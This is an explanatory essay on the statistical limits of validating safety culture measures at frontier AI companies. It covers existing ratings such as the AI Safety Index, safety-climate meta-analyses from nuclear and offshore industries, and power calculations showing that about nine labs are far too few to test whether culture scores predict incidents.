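# Statistical limits of validating safety culture measures across frontier AI developers

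## What it means to validate a safety culture measure

Safety culture is the shared beliefs, values and habits in an organisation that affect how safely it works. The term spread after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers used it to explain failings that went beyond the design of the reactor. Regulators and companies in nuclear power, oil and chemicals have since tried to measure it, mostly in the hope that poor scores will reveal problems before an accident happens.

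Some researchers now want the same warning from frontier labs, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential records and staff interviews examine these companies. It includes safety culture among the slow-moving features that call for a deep periodic assessment. If an auditor turned that assessment into a score, someone would still have to test whether the score is valid.

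Validating a safety measure usually means testing whether organisations with better scores go on to have fewer accidents. Researchers have done this in industries with many sites and found a weak relation. There are at most about a dozen frontier labs, and they have recorded almost no severe events, so researchers cannot run the test on them in the usual way.

### Culture, climate and questionnaires

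Much of a culture is hard to put into words. An engineer who delays a launch over an odd test result may not be able to say why that felt normal. Questionnaires measure something easier to describe, which psychologists call safety climate. It consists of employees' shared perceptions of safety policies, procedures and practices. A typical item asks staff how much they agree that their manager would support them if they stopped work over a safety concern. Researchers average the answers within a team or company, and check that colleagues roughly agree before treating the average as a property of the group.

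Climate can also change faster than culture. A new manager or one badly handled complaint may shift survey answers within months while older habits persist. A staff survey therefore measures climate, which is related to culture but distinct from it, at one moment. The looser phrase "culture measure" covers any score used to represent a lab's safety culture, whether it comes from a survey, interviews, behavioural indicators or outside graders.

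### Criterion, correlation and the two kinds of validity

A measure's criterion is the outcome it should predict. At a chemical plant, the criterion might be injuries or leaks, which operators in many countries must record by law. Frontier labs have no agreed equivalent. Candidates include security breaches, harm to users, the release of a model that failed the company's own safety tests and, most severely, a catastrophe such as an AI-assisted biological attack. A measure could predict one of these but not another, so anyone claiming that a score is "valid" needs to specify the criterion.

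Concurrent validity is how strongly a score relates to an outcome from the same period, and predictive validity is how strongly it relates to a later outcome.

| Invented lab | Culture score, year 1 | Accidents, year 1 | Accidents, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 50 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 40 | 5 | 4 |

Researchers usually express the strength of such a relation as a correlation, a number between −1 and +1. With x for the score, y for the accidents and a bar for the average, the formula is

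r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

For the year 2 accidents, the average score is 60 and the average number of accidents is 3. Lab A's score is 20 points above average and its accident count is 2 below, which gives a product of −40. The products for B, C, D and E are 0, 0, −20 and −20, so the numerator of the correlation is −80. The squared differences add up to 1,000 for the scores and 10 for the accidents, so the denominator is the square root of 1,000 × 10, which is 100. The correlation is therefore −0.80. The same calculation for the year 1 accidents gives −0.90. The minus sign means that better culture goes with fewer accidents, and zero would mean no straight-line relation.

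The −0.80 correlation is more useful than the −0.90, even though it is weaker. Staff who have just lived through an accident may rate their company lower, so part of the −0.90 may reflect the effect of accidents on the score. Year 2 accidents cannot have influenced a year 1 score, though a third factor could still have affected both. Five labs is also a very small sample. If Lab A had had four accidents in year 2 instead of one, the correlation would have weakened to −0.28.

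### What exists for frontier labs

The broadest measure is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance read evidence on nine companies, sorted under 37 indicators in six domains, and gave letter grades by domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale (A+ is 4.3, F is 0), averaged them across reviewers and then averaged the domains. It set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, not every reviewer graded every domain, and the individual grades stay confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the reviewers agreed, which is normally the first thing to check about a score based on judgement.

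| Company | Overall score | Governance and Accountability grade | Quality of whistleblowing policy (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 0.5 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.5 |

Only two of the 37 indicators deal with culture directly. "Risk Governance" includes a safety-oriented culture alongside items such as risk ownership and independent oversight. "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record" focuses on culture much more closely. It concerns whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, and its evidence includes documented whistleblowing cases, the use of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, what leaders say about internal critics,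 leaks, and departures over safety. The institute's best-practice notes for this indicator call for at least one anonymised survey, in effect a climate survey, in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

The Index has no culture score, because reviewers graded whole domains. The closest is the Governance and Accountability grade, which combines reporting culture with the company's legal structure and two indicators on its written whistleblowing policy. Anyone using that grade to measure culture would also be measuring a good deal of legal structure and written policy. The reviewers noticed that a company's conduct can differ from its policy. Meta's policy scored 4.7, not far behind the leaders, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. They had little evidence on DeepSeek, Z.ai and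 Mistral. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that no cases of retaliation had been reported.

The evidence, collected up to 3 June 2026, consists mostly of public model documentation, research papers, company policies and press reports. The Future of Life Institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, though Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions. The answers are the companies' official accounts of themselves and don't show how their staff see things. In the policy-quality ratings, an item scored zero if the institute had no information on it, so the ratings don't distinguish a company that disclosed nothing from one that has no policy. The institute concedes that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue safety culture.

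Validating the Index against incidents is also difficult because its scores already take incidents into account. One indicator covers each company's record of publicly reported safety incidents and its response to them, and the reporting-culture indicator counts past retaliation cases. A correlation between the July 2026 scores and incidents from before June would therefore be partly a correlation of those incidents with themselves. A clean test needs events that happened after evidence collection ended.

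A second set of scores covers only company documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. These frameworks are the companies' policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks from their models. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

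Three of the 65 criteria concern culture. On "tone from the top", Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon each scored 50%, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10%. On "risk culture", NVIDIA led with 75% for building risk awareness into daily work and running regular safety drills, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. On "speak-up culture", Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. (SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as the paper discloses.)

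These scores rate the text of a document. Part of xAI's 50% on risk culture came from a statement that the company may survey employees about future developments in AI. The Future of Life Institute's panel, which used more evidence and graded xAI later, gave it an F for governance and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Stelling and colleagues warn that their method may overrate companies that promise much and deliver little. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety documentation, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. The method may also underrate a company that has strong internal practice but a document that says little about it. Stelling and colleagues see no way for outsiders to tell these cases apart without independent audits.

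The two sets of scores broadly agree, with a correlation of about 0.87 between the overall scores of the five companies that appear in both. Some of this agreement comes from shared inputs, because the Index's section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, although the institute's panel did the grading. Even two fully independent sets of grades could agree with each other and both fail to predict accidents.

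The Index and the framework ratings grade companies on what they publish and what outsiders report about them. Neither includes a survey of employees about what working there is like, so neither measures climate. The closest thing to such a survey is an anonymous questionnaire from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people in AI companies who want to raise concerns. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover awareness of concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. An ethics board at Coventry University approved it.

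AIWI's survey is much closer to a climate measure, but it will not produce scores that anyone could validate. AIWI tells respondents that it does not "compare or rank companies", so that nobody gains by making an employer look better or worse. Every question is optional, including the one about which company the respondent works for. These choices probably make answers franker, but they remove the company-level averages that a validation study would need. Respondents also select themselves, and people with a grievance may be more likely to take part. AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to have appeared in the press by early October 2026.

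The remaining evidence is testimony. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and then resigned, as saying "We need to talk about culture." Mowshowitz also says that his own conversations with Anthropic staff show a stronger safety culture than at other labs, with exceptions that worry him. Someone in Robinson's position knows things that outside graders cannot see. But people who resign in protest are a small and unusual group, and their accounts cannot be turned into scores that are comparable across companies.

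### How many frontier labs there are

The number of frontier AI developers depends on who is counting and why. Stelling and colleagues name a "frontier five" that led on model capabilities when they wrote: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. AIWI's survey covers six companies, and the Index covers nine. The Future of Life Institute chose the nine based on a public leaderboard in April 2026, evidence of continued investment, and its wish to include North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek although the company had no model in the top ten at that point.

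Longer lists of developers include companies that have published a safety policy or signed a commitment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, the same twelve that Stelling and colleagues rated, and counts twenty that signed the voluntary commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Adding the twelve to the Index's nine gives sixteen different companies. But that total depends on which companies have published a policy, and it includes firms such as Cohere and Naver, which Stelling and colleagues place outside the frontier group. If companies are counted by capability, there are about a dozen or fewer.

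Brundage and colleagues define a frontier system as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under that definition, the set of frontier developers changes as the state of the art moves, and new developers can enter at any time. A study that followed the same labs for five years could lose some of them, and with nine labs, each loss removes 11% of the sample.

A real version of the invented table would have around nine rows. Its columns for severe accidents, which matter most, would be almost all zeros, and a column of zeros has no correlation with anything. A researcher could count lesser incidents to get some variation, but the labs would still differ in many ways besides culture. Anthropic and Mistral, at the top and bottom of the Index, also differ in home country, model capability, how much they publish and how closely the press watches them. Any of these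 differences could make a lab look safer or more dangerous than it is, and nine rows are too few to separate their effects.

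## How well safety culture predicts accidents in industries with many sites

In industries with many sites, the usual figure for the correlation between a group's safety climate and its later injuries is about −0.24, from a 2010 meta-analysis. This is much weaker than the −0.80 in the invented table, a correlation at which nine companies might be enough for a validation study. The sample size a study needs depends heavily on this figure, so its source and reliability matter.

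### The benchmark correlation

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of published and unpublished studies comparing safety climate surveys with workplace injuries. It includes only studies that showed whether the injuries came before or after the survey, and it analyses studies of individual workers separately from studies of groups. The group results matter more here because a culture score for a frontier lab would describe the company, not individual employees.

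Beus and colleagues combined eleven studies that related a group's safety climate to its later injuries. The studies covered 448 groups according to the paper's results table, or 458 according to its method section. The average correlation was −0.22, or −0.24 after correcting for random error in the survey scores, which pulls a correlation towards zero. They did not correct for errors in the injury records, because studies rarely report how reliable those records are. A group could be a work crew, a site or a whole organisation, so most of the groups may not be separate companies.

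The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in injury rates that goes with variation in scores, here about 6%. If scores and injury rates both follow bell curves, the better-scoring of two randomly chosen groups would have fewer later injuries about 58% of the time, against 50% by chance.

The correlation also varies widely between settings. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation has a standard deviation of 0.21 across settings, with a 95% credibility interval from −0.65 to 0.18, the range in which it should fall in 95% of settings. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, better climate goes with more injuries in about one setting in eight. The confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the average itself, ran from −0.37 to −0.07 for the uncorrected average. The average relation is therefore probably real, but no one can know in advance whether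 the relation in a new industry will be strong, negligible or reversed.

Some of the spread comes from differences in survey topics. Employees' views of how committed management was to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries, across ten studies and 431 groups. This was the only separate survey topic for which Beus and colleagues could show that the credibility interval (−0.41 to −0.18) excluded zero. Views of safety procedures and of safety communication each had a correlation of +0.19, meaning that more favorable views went with more injuries, though each figure is based on only 96 groups. Two surveys intended to measure safety climate can therefore differ a good deal in how well they predict injuries.

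### Accidents also change the scores

Beus and colleagues also calculated the correlation between safety climate and injuries that happened before the survey, using ten studies of 251 groups. The corrected correlation was −0.29, slightly stronger than the −0.24 for later injuries. The likely reason is that staff who have just lived through an accident may rate their employer lower, which is also why the −0.90 in the invented table was suspect. Lower ratings after accidents would produce a negative correlation even if climate had no effect on injuries.

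It is hard to tell from the two averages how much this happens. Beus and colleagues call the difference between them "very small", and a 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke found the opposite pattern, with a stronger correlation for later injuries (−0.33) than for earlier ones (−0.22). Clarke mixed studies of individuals with studies of groups, however, which makes the comparison uncertain. A correlation with past injuries also has other possible explanations. If a site's climate stays the same for years, the habits that will cause next year's accidents also caused last year's. An inherently dangerous site could also have frequent accidents and negative survey answers every year.

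Counting only later accidents reduces the problem but does not remove it. Sites with many accidents in one year tend to have many in the next, so a score that merely reflects past accidents will seem to predict future ones. Researchers can check for this with a partial correlation, which estimates the relation between score and later accidents among sites with the same earlier record. With S for the score, E for earlier accidents and L for later accidents, the formula is

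r(SL, given E) = (r(SL) − r(SE) × r(EL)) / √((1 − r(SE)²) × (1 − r(EL)²))

The meta-analysis gives a correlation of −0.24 between safety climate and later accidents, r(SL), and −0.29 between safety climate and earlier accidents, r(SE). It does not give r(EL), the correlation between earlier and later accidents. If r(EL) is 0.5, the partial correlation between safety climate and later accidents, controlling for earlier accidents, is (−0.24 + 0.145) / 0.83 = −0.11. It would be −0.17 if r(EL) were 0.3, and −0.05 if r(EL) were 0.7. These results are only illustrations, because the two inputs from the meta-analysis come from different sets of studies. But they suggest that a regulator who already has a site's accident log may learn much less from a climate survey than −0.24 implies.

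Many safety climate surveys include questions about how dangerous the job is, which measure the hazard and not the employer's attitude to it. Beus and colleagues found that surveys with more of these off-topic questions correlated more strongly with past injuries, although they had expected the questions to add noise and weaken the correlation. Choosing a survey because it correlates well with past injuries could therefore mean choosing the one that measures climate least well.

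Many newer studies are large but retrospective. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* (Geczik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used two survey waves from US fire departments, with 22,719 respondents in 275 departments and 16,882 in 170. In the first wave, each extra point on a 100-point scale of supervisor support was associated with about 5% lower odds of injury. However, the survey asked firefighters whether they had been injured in the previous 12 months, so the injuries came before the scores. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (Min, Jang and colleagues, 2024) covered Korean workers, and *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries* (Shabani, Moen and colleagues, 2025) covered four sites in Tanzania. Both studies were cross-sectional, measuring climate and injuries at a single point in time, so they cannot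 show which came first.

Reviews since 2019 don't revise the benchmark either. *The relationship between safety climate and safety performance* (Syed-Yahya, Idris and Noblet, 2022) reviews studies of employees' safety behavior, not accident numbers. *How is safety climate formed* (He, 2019) calls climate "a robust predictor of safety outcomes", citing Beus and colleagues among others. That seems to overstate a relation whose credibility interval includes zero.

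### How long a score stays useful

Accidents are rare, so counting them for longer helps distinguish between sites, and those that looked identical after three months may look different after two years. But over longer periods the safety climate shifts, equipment changes, companies merge, and a site's safety culture score gradually becomes out of date.

Beus and colleagues saw reasons why either effect might be larger, and in their data the ageing of the score had the larger effect. The eleven studies counted later injuries over nine and a half months on average, and the correlation moved towards zero as the period grew. The length of the period accounted for 39% of the variation between the studies' results, but that figure is fragile because there were only eleven studies, which also differed in industry and questionnaire. The length of the period made no difference to the correlation with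 earlier injuries, perhaps because people remember a serious injury for a long time.

*The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014), from the same research group, compared survey scores at a large multinational chemical manufacturer with incident rates before and after the survey. The trade magazine Safety+Health reported in *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says* that scores from 42 sites in a dozen countries predicted incidents best within one month and less well in the second and third. Bergman, the lead researcher, said that from four months out the scores had "basically no predictive power".

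If that held everywhere, an annual survey would be out of date for most of the year. But the finding comes from one company, and sites that share senior management and written policies may differ only temporarily. Differences between separate companies could last longer, and the evidence from nuclear power suggests a slower decline.

### Sixty-three nuclear sites

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is the most complete test in any single industry. Morrow and Barnes worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Koves for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body. In the summer of 2010 the survey team invited 6,333 randomly chosen staff, about 100 per site, and received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97% of the operating nuclear plants in the United States. The researchers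 checked that colleagues at the same site gave similar answers, averaged the answers by site, and compared the averages with eleven performance indicators for 2010 and again for 2011.

| Indicator | Correlation with culture score, 2010 | Correlation with culture score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns ("scrams") | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
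| Inspection findings with a cause that cuts across the plant | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Findings of that kind about human performance | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Findings of that kind about spotting and fixing problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Unresolved plant-wide themes in the findings | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 |
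| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Industrial accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |
| Average of the eleven | −0.26 | −0.27 |

Twenty-one of the 22 correlations are negative, and the averages are close to the −0.24 from the meta-analysis. There is no sign that the correlations weakened in the second year. Morrow and colleagues say that the 2010 correlations tended to be stronger and more consistent, which is true of scrams and inspection findings but not of the average for the overall score. Staff answered the survey in June, July and August, after some of the 2010 events had already happened, so the 2011 column is the better test of prediction.

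The industrial accident rate is the indicator most like the injuries in the meta-analysis, and its correlation with safety culture went from about zero in 2010 to −0.25 in 2011. A study with only the 2010 data would have found no relation between culture and accidents, while one with only the 2011 data would have found a relation close to the benchmark. Neither correlation was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that chance would produce one at least that strong 5% of the time or more if no relation existed. With 63 sites, the threshold for significance is about 0.25 in either direction.

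Morrow and colleagues describe the significant correlations as ranging from −0.26 to −0.45, which they call a medium effect. The significance threshold excludes every correlation weaker than 0.25, so this range is bound to look strong. The average over all 22 correlations is a fairer figure, and it is at the weak end of their range.

The paper reports many more correlations than the table above. The survey had an overall score and nine component scores, such as management commitment and training quality. Correlating these ten scores with eleven indicators in each of two years gives 220 correlations. If the correlations were independent and no real relation existed, about 11 would be significant at the 5% level by chance, but 97 were.

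The 220 tests are far from independent. Management commitment had a correlation of 0.98 with the overall score, so those two rows nearly repeat the same tests. The inspection findings about human performance are a subset of the broader count of findings. A single real relation, or a single accidental pattern across the 63 sites, would therefore show up dozens of times in the table. The overall score alone passed in 13 of 22 tests, where chance would give about one, but even those 13 overlap. The consistent direction makes a real relation likely, but the count of 97 is a poor guide to its strength.

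Several of the indicators also depend on someone's opinion of the plant's culture. The commission's inspectors attach a cross-cutting cause to a finding when they think the finding points to a wider weakness, and Morrow and colleagues describe these categories as conceptually related to safety culture. Staff allegations come from the same workforce that answered the survey. Part of the table therefore shows that two groups agree about a plant, which is useful but easier than predicting a breakdown. Scrams and chemical impurities are more independent tests, and the results on them were reasonably good.

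The results looked stronger still when the researchers entered all nine component scores into one equation, which accounted for 23% to 52% of the variation in nine of the eleven indicators in 2010. But with 63 sites, nine random predictors would account for about 15% on average. After the paper adjusts for this, the share falls from 20% to 6% for scrams in 2011 and from 10% to below zero for all inspection findings in 2011. The share for allegations remained high, at 39% after adjustment.

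Morrow and colleagues surveyed each site once and call their findings exploratory. They write that a correlation between two snapshots cannot establish that culture causes performance, and they recommend repeated surveys alongside several years of performance data. They also say nobody knows whether the results apply to other industries.

Repeated surveys elsewhere have not settled whether safety climate predicts accidents. Morrow and colleagues summarise a five-year study by Neal and Griffin (2006), in which a work group's climate predicted its members' motivation to work safely, which then influenced how safely they behaved. Safe behaviour predicted fewer accidents in the following year, but climate did not. Neal and Griffin attributed this to climate being further back in the chain of causes. If they are right, a climate survey will always predict accidents less well than direct observation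 of what people do.

### Missing data on the worst accidents

Accidents at nuclear plants are so rare that Morrow and colleagues had to rely on lesser events. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) had the same problem in *Leading and lagging*, a study of a large multinational company that handles hazardous chemicals. They matched the survey answers of 7,728 employees at 62 sites to the company's incident records from the year before and the year after the survey. The company graded environmental releases, fires and explosions, and property damage by severity, from "learning events" and near misses up to Level 3, which for property damage meant a loss of more than $150,000.

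Level 3 incidents were so rare that the researchers left them out. As a result, the survey could not show whether safety culture predicts disasters, even with nearly 8,000 respondents. Some of its questions came from a survey that an independent panel used at BP's US refineries after the 2005 explosion in Texas City.

The evidence that safety culture predicts lesser incidents is thin. Payne and colleagues calculated 288 correlations between 12 survey statements and three types of incident at four levels of severity, using both earlier and later incidents. Fifteen were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would give about 14 if the tests were independent. Of the 144 correlations with later incidents, five were significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. All 15 significant correlations were negative, which chance would rarely produce if the tests were independent, but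 nine of them came from one statement about good routine housekeeping. The strongest, −0.44, was between that statement and small fires in the following year.

Payne and colleagues conclude that climate is both a leading and a lagging indicator, meaning that it relates to incidents after the survey as well as before it. That conclusion rests on three of the 12 statements. Housekeeping may well matter, since a tidy plant has fewer hazards and is probably better run. The researchers also note that 62 sites gave them little power to detect small effects, and that the company had a strong safety record. A question cannot be used to distinguish safe sites from dangerous ones when nearly every site does well on it.

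The meta-analysis provides little evidence about severity. Only two of its eleven studies, covering 50 groups, were limited to injuries that US employers must record, which broadly means those that need more than first aid. These injuries had a correlation of −0.08 with earlier climate, compared with a corrected correlation of −0.26 in the nine studies that also counted minor injuries. The confidence intervals overlap, so Beus and colleagues could not conclude that severity makes a difference. They had, however, predicted a weaker correlation for more serious injuries, because minor injuries are closer to everyday behaviour. Even the recordable injuries include cuts that need stitches, which are far less severe than an explosion.

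Minor events enter the data only if someone reports them. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. That fear is presumably greater at sites with a poor safety climate, so the worst sites may have misleadingly clean records. Near-miss counts depend even more on reporting, since sites where people speak up will log more near misses. In the data from Payne and colleagues, all 36 correlations between survey statements and later near misses fell between −0.14 and 0.11. Honest reporting at the better sites could have hidden a real difference in safety, but the data cannot show whether it did.

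### Thirteen offshore installations

The study closest in size to a comparison of frontier labs comes from the oil and gas industry. *Safety climate, safety management practice and safety performance in offshore environments* (Mearns, Whitaker and Flin, 2003) reports surveys of workers on 13 offshore installations in each of two years, with 682 respondents in one year and 806 in the other. Only nine installations took part in both years, the same as the number of companies in the AI Safety Index.

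The study had advantages that no one comparing frontier labs has. The University of Aberdeen's *Factoring the Human into Offshore Safety* describes what appears to be the same project. Thirteen oil and gas companies and contractors paid for it with the offshore division of Britain's workplace safety regulator. The companies also supplied safety data for particular installations over two years, so the researchers could rank the installations on climate, management practices and accident rates.

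Mearns and colleagues report that certain climate scales were associated with both official accident statistics and the share of workers who said they had had an accident in the previous 12 months. Proficiency in some management practices was also associated with fewer accidents, although only eight installations a year supplied that information. Morrow and colleagues summarize the same study more cautiously, reporting that installation-level correlations between climate and accident rates were in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and were much stronger in the first year than in the second.

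Morrow and colleagues attribute this result to the small sample size. With 13 installations, a correlation must be at least about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, more than twice the benchmark.

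## Statistical power with nine companies

With nine companies, a correlation must reach about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The benchmark from other industries is 0.24, so a study of nine labs would almost certainly miss a relation of that size, even a real one. (The calculations below use the size of a correlation and ignore the minus sign, except where direction matters.)

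Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result if a relation of a given size exists. It rises with the size of the relation and the number of organisations, and falls as the significance threshold gets stricter. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, which *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) gives as the standard requirement for prospective studies in public health.

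### The calculation for nine labs

Correlations from small samples scatter unevenly. If the true correlation is 0.8, a sample correlation can't go above 1 but can easily fall to 0.4. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this in 1915 by stretching the scale near its ends. On the stretched scale, sample values form roughly a bell curve whose width depends only on the number of organisations, n:

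z = artanh(r) = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

standard error of z = 1 / √(n − 3)

Fisher's z-transformation hardly changes small correlations (0.24 becomes 0.2448), but it changes 0.9 to 1.47. With nine labs, the standard error of the transformed correlation, or the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is 1/√6 ≈ 0.408.

An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. With nine companies, that distance is 1.96 × 0.4082 = 0.800, which converts back to a correlation of 0.66. Fisher's method is an approximation, and the exact test gives 0.67.

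Suppose the true correlation is 0.24. On Fisher's scale it lies 0.2448 / 0.4082 = 0.60 standard errors from zero, so the study succeeds only if chance pushes the estimate a further 1.36 standard errors out. With D for the true value of z, s for the standard error and Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve below x, the formula is

power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s) + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

= 1 − Φ(1.36) + Φ(−2.56) = 0.087 + 0.005 = 0.092

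With nine companies, the study's power is about 9%. The chance of a significant result in the wrong direction is 0.5%. If there were no relation, the study would produce a significant result 5% of the time, so 9% is only slightly better than chance.

To get 80% power, the true value must lie 2.802 standard errors from zero: 1.960 to reach the threshold, plus 0.842 because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.842 standard errors below its centre. Solving for n gives

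n = (2.802 / 0.2448)² + 3 = 134

A validation study would need about 134 frontier labs to detect a correlation of 0.24 with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. With nine labs, the standard error of Fisher's z is 1/√6 = 0.4082, so the true z would have to be 2.802 × 0.4082 = 1.144 for the same power, which is a correlation of 0.82.

| Number of organisations | Where the number comes from | Standard error of z | Smallest significant correlation | Power if the true correlation is 0.24 | True correlation needed for 80% power |
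|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Companies in the AI Safety Index | 0.41 | 0.67 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 13 | Offshore installations | 0.32 | 0.55 | 12% | 0.71 |
| 16 | Companies in the Index or with a published safety policy | 0.28 | 0.50 | 14% | 0.65 |
| 63 | US nuclear sites | 0.13 | 0.25 | 47% | 0.35 |
| 134 | Needed for 80% power | 0.09 | 0.17 | 80% | 0.24 |

Broadening the definition of a frontier lab to include sixteen companies instead of nine raises statistical power by only five percentage points, and some of the added companies are not at the frontier.

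Even the nuclear study had slightly less than an even chance of detecting the benchmark on any one indicator. Before looking at the data, Morrow and colleagues expected correlations of 0.20 to 0.30, which gives a power of between 35% and 67% with 63 sites. Their overall culture score had an average correlation of 0.26 with the performance indicators. At that size, about 12 of the 22 tests should be significant, and 13 were. One modest relation running through all the indicators would produce this mix of significant and non-significant results, so there is no need to explain why culture is related to scrams in one year and not to human error in the next.

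### If the true relation is stronger or weaker than the benchmark

The 0.24 correlation is an average over very different settings, and the correlation at frontier labs could be stronger. The next table keeps the number of labs at nine and varies the true correlation.

| True correlation | Reason to consider it | Power with nine labs | Labs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | Illustrative value after allowing for earlier accidents | 6% | 646 |
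| 0.24 | Benchmark | 9% | 134 |
| 0.30 | Management commitment to safety | 12% | 85 |
| 0.50 | About twice the benchmark | 27% | 29 |
| 0.65 | Strong end of the range across settings | 48% | 16 |
| 0.80 | The invented table of five labs | 77% | 10 |
| 0.90 | Near-perfect prediction | 95% | 7 |

A correlation of 0.65 is the favourable end of the credibility interval that Beus and colleagues calculated. Even if the true correlation were that strong, a study of nine labs would miss it about half the time.

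The correlation could be stronger at frontier labs than in the benchmark studies, because the labs' safety cultures may vary more and greater variation tends to raise a correlation. US nuclear plants share a regulator and an industry safety body, while frontier labs work in several countries under different laws, and some have far more developed safety programmes than others. If the labs' cultures varied twice as much as those in the benchmark studies, and a given difference in culture had the same effect on accidents, the correlation would rise from 0.24 to about 0.44. That would still give only 21% power with nine labs. If their cultures varied half as much, the correlation would fall to about 0.12, and a study would need more than 500 labs.

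A one-sided test also helps a little, because it counts only results in the expected direction. The correlation needed for significance falls to about 0.58, and the power to detect a true correlation of 0.24 rises to 15%. However, the researcher can no longer report a relation in the opposite direction as a finding, and some kinds of climate question were associated with more injuries in the meta-analysis.

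All these figures are probably optimistic. They assume that scores and accident rates follow bell curves, that the labs are independent of one another, and that the researcher controls for nothing else. Accident counts at nine labs would not follow a bell curve, and each control variable reduces power about as much as losing a lab. Surveying more people at each lab makes the scores more precise but doesn't add to the sample of nine labs.

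### Significant results from nine labs exaggerate

When a study with 9% power does find a significant correlation, it overstates the true one. If the true correlation is 0.24 and only correlations above 0.67 are significant, every significant result must be at least 0.67 / 0.24 = 2.8 times the true value. Culture scores would then appear to account for at least 44% of the variation in accidents, when the true figure is about 6%.

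Gelman and Carlin call this a Type M (magnitude) error and measure it with an exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true size. For nine labs and a true correlation of 0.24, the significant correlations would average about 0.75 in size, so the ratio is about 3.1. They also define a Type S (sign) error as a significant result in the wrong direction. Its rate, from the two parts of the power calculation, is 0.005 / 0.092, or about 6%, so roughly one significant result in 18 would suggest that labs with a better safety culture have more accidents.

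According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggerated effect estimates become a problem when statistical power is below 50%, and sign errors when it is below 10%. A study of nine labs has power below both thresholds.

Gelman and Carlin discuss a psychology study that found a statistically significant 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, shortly before the 2012 US presidential election. Voters rarely change their minds during a modern presidential campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took two points as the largest plausible difference. If the true difference were two points, the study's standard error of 8.1 points would give it a power of 6%. A significant result would on average be 9.7 times too large, and it would have the wrong sign 24% of the time. The calculation is a reason to be more cautious about significant results from small, noisy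 studies, although Gelman and Carlin point out that many people find them especially impressive because they had to overcome such poor odds.

The same effect is milder in the nuclear study, where the 13 significant correlations for the overall score average 0.33, compared with 0.26 for all 22.

Statisticians disagree about how useful these error rates are. Lakens and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that researchers should instead report either the critical effect size (the smallest observed effect that could be statistically significant) or an estimate corrected for selection. For nine labs, the critical effect size is the 0.67 calculated earlier, so both approaches would lead to the same warning.

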